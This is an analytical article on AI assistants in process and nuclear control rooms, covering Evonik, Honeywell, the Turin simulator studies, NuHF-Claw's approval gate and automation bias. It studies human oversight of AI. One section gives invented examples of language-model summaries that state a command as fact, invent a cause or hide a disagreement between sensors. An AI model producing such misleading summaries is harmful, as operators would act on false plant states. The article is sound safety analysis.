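Evonik, a German chemical company, uses an assistant that recommends operating conditions instead of predicting problems. Its engineers ran more than a million simulations and used the results to build faster models, which combine machine learning with the physics and chemistry of the process. The models recommend new settings within seconds when the feed changes. They are in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium.

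After Evonik introduced an operator dashboard based on one of these models in late 2024, daily steam use in a distillation process fell by an average of 6 percent, Chemical Processing reports. The product stayed within specification. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and a 6 percent drop in output would probably have cut daily steam use by a similar amount without the dashboard. Comparing steam use per tonne of product in alternating weeks with and without the recommendations would give better evidence.

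Saving steam is a sensible first use for an assistant because slightly wrong advice will usually waste energy rather than cause an accident. In Evonik's published method, operators also review each recommendation before they change anything. However, Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system, which would remove the review or make it much easier to skip.

Honeywell introduced its Experion Cognition platform in June 2026 with a trial at Borouge International's Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi. The platform takes automated decisions as well as making recommendations, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Its AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations.

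Jim Masso, who runs Honeywell's process automation business, said the platform "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The same announcement calls the Borouge trial a proof of concept and mentions potential for higher efficiency but no measured gain.

Honeywell also expects each operator to look after more of the plant, and less experienced operators to run it as well as veterans. Both are plausible while the agents work. If the agents fail, a less experienced operator has to take over more equipment, which worsens the problem Bainbridge described in 1983. The display would at least need to list what the agents have done, so that the operator doesn't repeat or undo it.

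### Paper, screen or AI guidance

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe an experiment that compared AI guidance with ordinary procedures. Their 92 volunteers were mostly chemical engineering master's students in Turin, with some doctoral students and professors. After 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures, they ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Each person worked in one of four groups:

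| Group | Alarms | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen, with AI advice |

The AI system in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) combined a probabilistic model of causes and decisions with reinforcement learning, and was not a language model. It added to the screen the root cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm, and a shortened procedure for dealing with the failure.

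No group had AI advice with the white alarms, so the experiment can't show whether an assistant would make up for a poor alarm list.

Everyone worked through the same three scenarios in order of difficulty:

1. The pressure controller on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The tank's nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and adjust the pump in the meantime.
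3. A temperature controller failed in the heat recovery section and set off an alarm flood. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

The researchers recorded every action in the simulator. They also measured workload and situation awareness with questionnaires, asked questions during the runs, and tracked eye movements and heart rate.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed the simulator records of 87 participants. The most relevant comparison is between groups 3 and 4, which differed only in the AI advice:

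| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take manual control | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | No significant difference |
| Time to recover | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | Not measured |
| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No significant difference |
| Severity of the outcome | No significant difference | Better with AI | No significant difference |
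| Share of participants who failed | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

About five of the 96 tests in the paper's three group comparisons would be significant by chance alone. The gains in time are unlikely to be among them, because their p-values were below 0.001.

Part of the gain probably came from earlier notice. The AI group could receive a suggestion in the second minute, before the other groups received an alarm. An early warning without a recommended action might have produced some of the same benefit.

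In the alarm flood, coloured priorities seemed to help more than AI did. Fewer participants failed in group 2 than in group 1 (p = 0.034), and group 2 kept the reactor safe for longer (p = 0.002). The difference in failures could easily be one of the five chance findings.

The third scenario was also a limited test of the AI. Only a field operator could repair the cooling fault, so control room staff could at best hold the temperature down and wait, which left the AI few useful actions to recommend. The result therefore doesn't establish that AI advice is useless in alarm floods, but it gives plants no reason to count on it there.

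### Missed suggestions and conflicting instructions

The researchers' notes on the runs are in some ways more useful than the statistics. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants did not immediately notice the AI suggestion, and that others skipped crucial steps while following it and failed to solve the problem.

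Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI advice. Some used the advice only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and gave up on the AI. Advice that shortens a procedure can seem to contradict it when a step is omitted without explanation. The display could mark the omitted steps in the full procedure and give the reason beside each.

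Participants also often couldn't tell whether an action had worked. If the tank pressure takes two minutes to recover after a valve opens, someone who expects an immediate change may decide that the advice was wrong and try something else. With a line such as "pressure should start rising by 14:06", they would know how long to wait.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators use their own judgement first and see the AI's suggestions only if they ask for help. This would keep operators in practice, but they would lose the early advice that probably produced much of the gain. As a compromise, the display could show the warning immediately and the recommended steps on request.

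### Summaries written by a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Automation World reports that Honeywell's assistant uses language models to analyse site data and advise operators. A system that summarises a plant in words would typically work like this:

1. A program selects readings, alarms and operators' notes from a recent period, such as the last ten minutes.
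2. It turns them into lines of text, such as "Steam generator level: 50% at 14:00, 38% at 14:02, shutdown at 25%".
3. It searches the plant's procedures and past reports for related passages and adds them.
4. The language model writes a summary of this material.
5. Ideally, another program checks the numbers and equipment names in the summary against the data.

Most omissions happen in the first two steps, before the language model writes anything. Novovoronezh's 170,000 signals, recorded once a second for ten minutes, would produce 102 million values. The selection program has to discard nearly all of them, and if it leaves out the one drifting pressure, even the best language model can't include it in the summary.

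The writing step has risks of its own. The following examples are invented, but the first is based on the valve at Three Mile Island:

| Plant data | Summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Command sent to close relief valve; drain pipe still hot | "The relief valve has closed." | Treats a command as a fact and omits the contrary evidence |
| Pump stopped at 14:02:10; oil pressure low at 14:02:12 | "The pump stopped because of low oil pressure." | Invents a cause; the pressure fell afterwards |
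| Two level sensors read 38% and 52% | "The level is about 45%." | Hides a disagreement between sensors |

All three summaries are short, fluent and easy to believe. The numbers check in step 5 would miss the first two, because neither contains a wrong number. A language model is especially likely to make the causal claim, since the reports it was trained on usually explain why a pump stopped.

Fixed sentence templates are safer than a language model for stating facts. A program can fill in "Relief valve: close command sent 04:00, position not confirmed" directly from the data. A language model could then list possible causes below, marked as suggestions. The display is a little harder to read, but an operator in an upset needs to know which statements come from sensors.

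### A nuclear assistant that needs approval

In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University in Beijing propose an assistant for nuclear control rooms that would restrict its own advice. It is meant to prevent a language model from recommending a plausible but unsafe step, and to leave the final decision with the operator.

The design divides the work among several programs. One diagnoses the initial fault from reactor data, and another matches the written procedure to the buttons and pages on the screen. A third simulates how an operator would read, remember and click, to estimate how long the task will take. A fourth uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error. A safety gate combines these estimates into a risk score. If the risk is low, the assistant may help the operator move between screen pages. If it is high, the assistant may only suggest an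 action, explain the risk and wait for approval.

The matching program builds on *AutoGraph* (2025), in which Xiao, Tong and colleagues recorded where people clicked on a reactor simulator and mapped its screens. A program can use such a map to find instructions that look simple on paper but take many clicks. One navigation sequence in the NuHF-Claw study took 11 actions, and a plant could shorten it without an AI assistant.

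The test of NuHF-Claw was small. The paper first describes three graduate students and later refers to six participants. It reports about three hours of data from sessions of 20 to 40 minutes, more than three people could have produced in one session each. The AutoGraph experiment had six students, the same session lengths and the same total amount of data, so the two papers may share data.

Xiao and colleagues report that predicted task times closely matched recorded ones and that predicted workload agreed with questionnaires. These results support the operator simulation, but they don't show that the gate stops bad advice, because they include no trial in which operators received unsafe recommendations that the gate had to catch.

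The language model may also be too slow. Its risk estimate takes up to 150 seconds. In the earlier example of a failed feedwater pump, the operator had only 100 seconds to start the reserve pump and be sure of preventing a shutdown.

### Screens that rearrange themselves

An assistant could also choose what the operator sees. If a feedwater pump failed, generative AI could put the pump, the steam generator levels and the relevant procedure on one screen. The operator would not have to search for pages, but something else, such as the condenser pressure, would have to leave the screen to make room. The operator would then again see only a small part of the plant at a time.

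For *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis written with the control system manufacturer ABB, Öberg (2026) interviewed eight oil and gas operators about adaptive screens. She combined their views with earlier research to produce six design principles. She recommends limited, predictable changes rather than fully dynamic screens, with a stable layout and the operator in control of both the process and the display.

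This agrees with what operators liked about the old panels, where each reading had a fixed place. Designers could apply it by keeping the normal screens unchanged and reserving a single panel for whatever the AI selects. The operator could close the panel or pin a reading to it.

Öberg evaluated the principles in a workshop with six designers, who found them easiest to apply to familiar matters such as alarm handling. The workshop tested whether designers can use the principles, but not whether operators notice more or make fewer mistakes. Testing that requires a working prototype, which she recommends as the next step.

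### Agreeing with the AI too easily

Evonik's dashboard and the Tsinghua design both rely on an operator to catch bad advice, which works only if operators sometimes reject it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* gives a worrying example from Catalonia's prison system, where an algorithm predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff agree with it 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of its predictions that someone will reoffend are right.

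The two percentages are not directly comparable, because staff also agree with predictions that someone will not reoffend, and most of those may be correct. But the agreement rate limits how many errors a human check can catch. If an assistant made 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, operators who agreed with 96.8 percent would reject only 32, so they would accept at least 68 wrong ones.

Plant operators have an advantage over prison staff because they can often see within minutes whether an action worked. The students in Turin tended to rely on the AI too little, but they had used it for only about two hours. Operators who have seen an assistant be right for two years may stop checking it. The experiment could not measure this because none of its three scenarios was designed to include wrong advice.

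Designers have suggested linking each of the assistant's statements to its source readings so that the operator can check it. This helps only if the operator follows the links, and following eight at five seconds each would take 40 seconds, so the most important readings should appear beside the advice. Even then, a false sensor reading would seem to confirm the advice based on it. The Turin experiment did not test such links.

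Confidence estimates brought no benefit in at least one test, the collision-detection experiment. They also have to be accurate, meaning that about 80 of every 100 forecasts the assistant gives with 80 percent confidence should come true. Checking this over 100 forecasts takes almost two years if the assistant makes one such forecast a week, and the count starts again if engineers retrain the model.

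A fixed layout makes it easier to find the evidence against a recommendation, but it doesn't make operators look for it. Asking them for their own judgement before they see the AI's might encourage them to look. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments that varied when people received the AI's assessment. The experiments simulated decisions in the justice system, where a person can take time to think. A control room operator with 100 seconds to start a pump may have to see the advice first and check it while acting.
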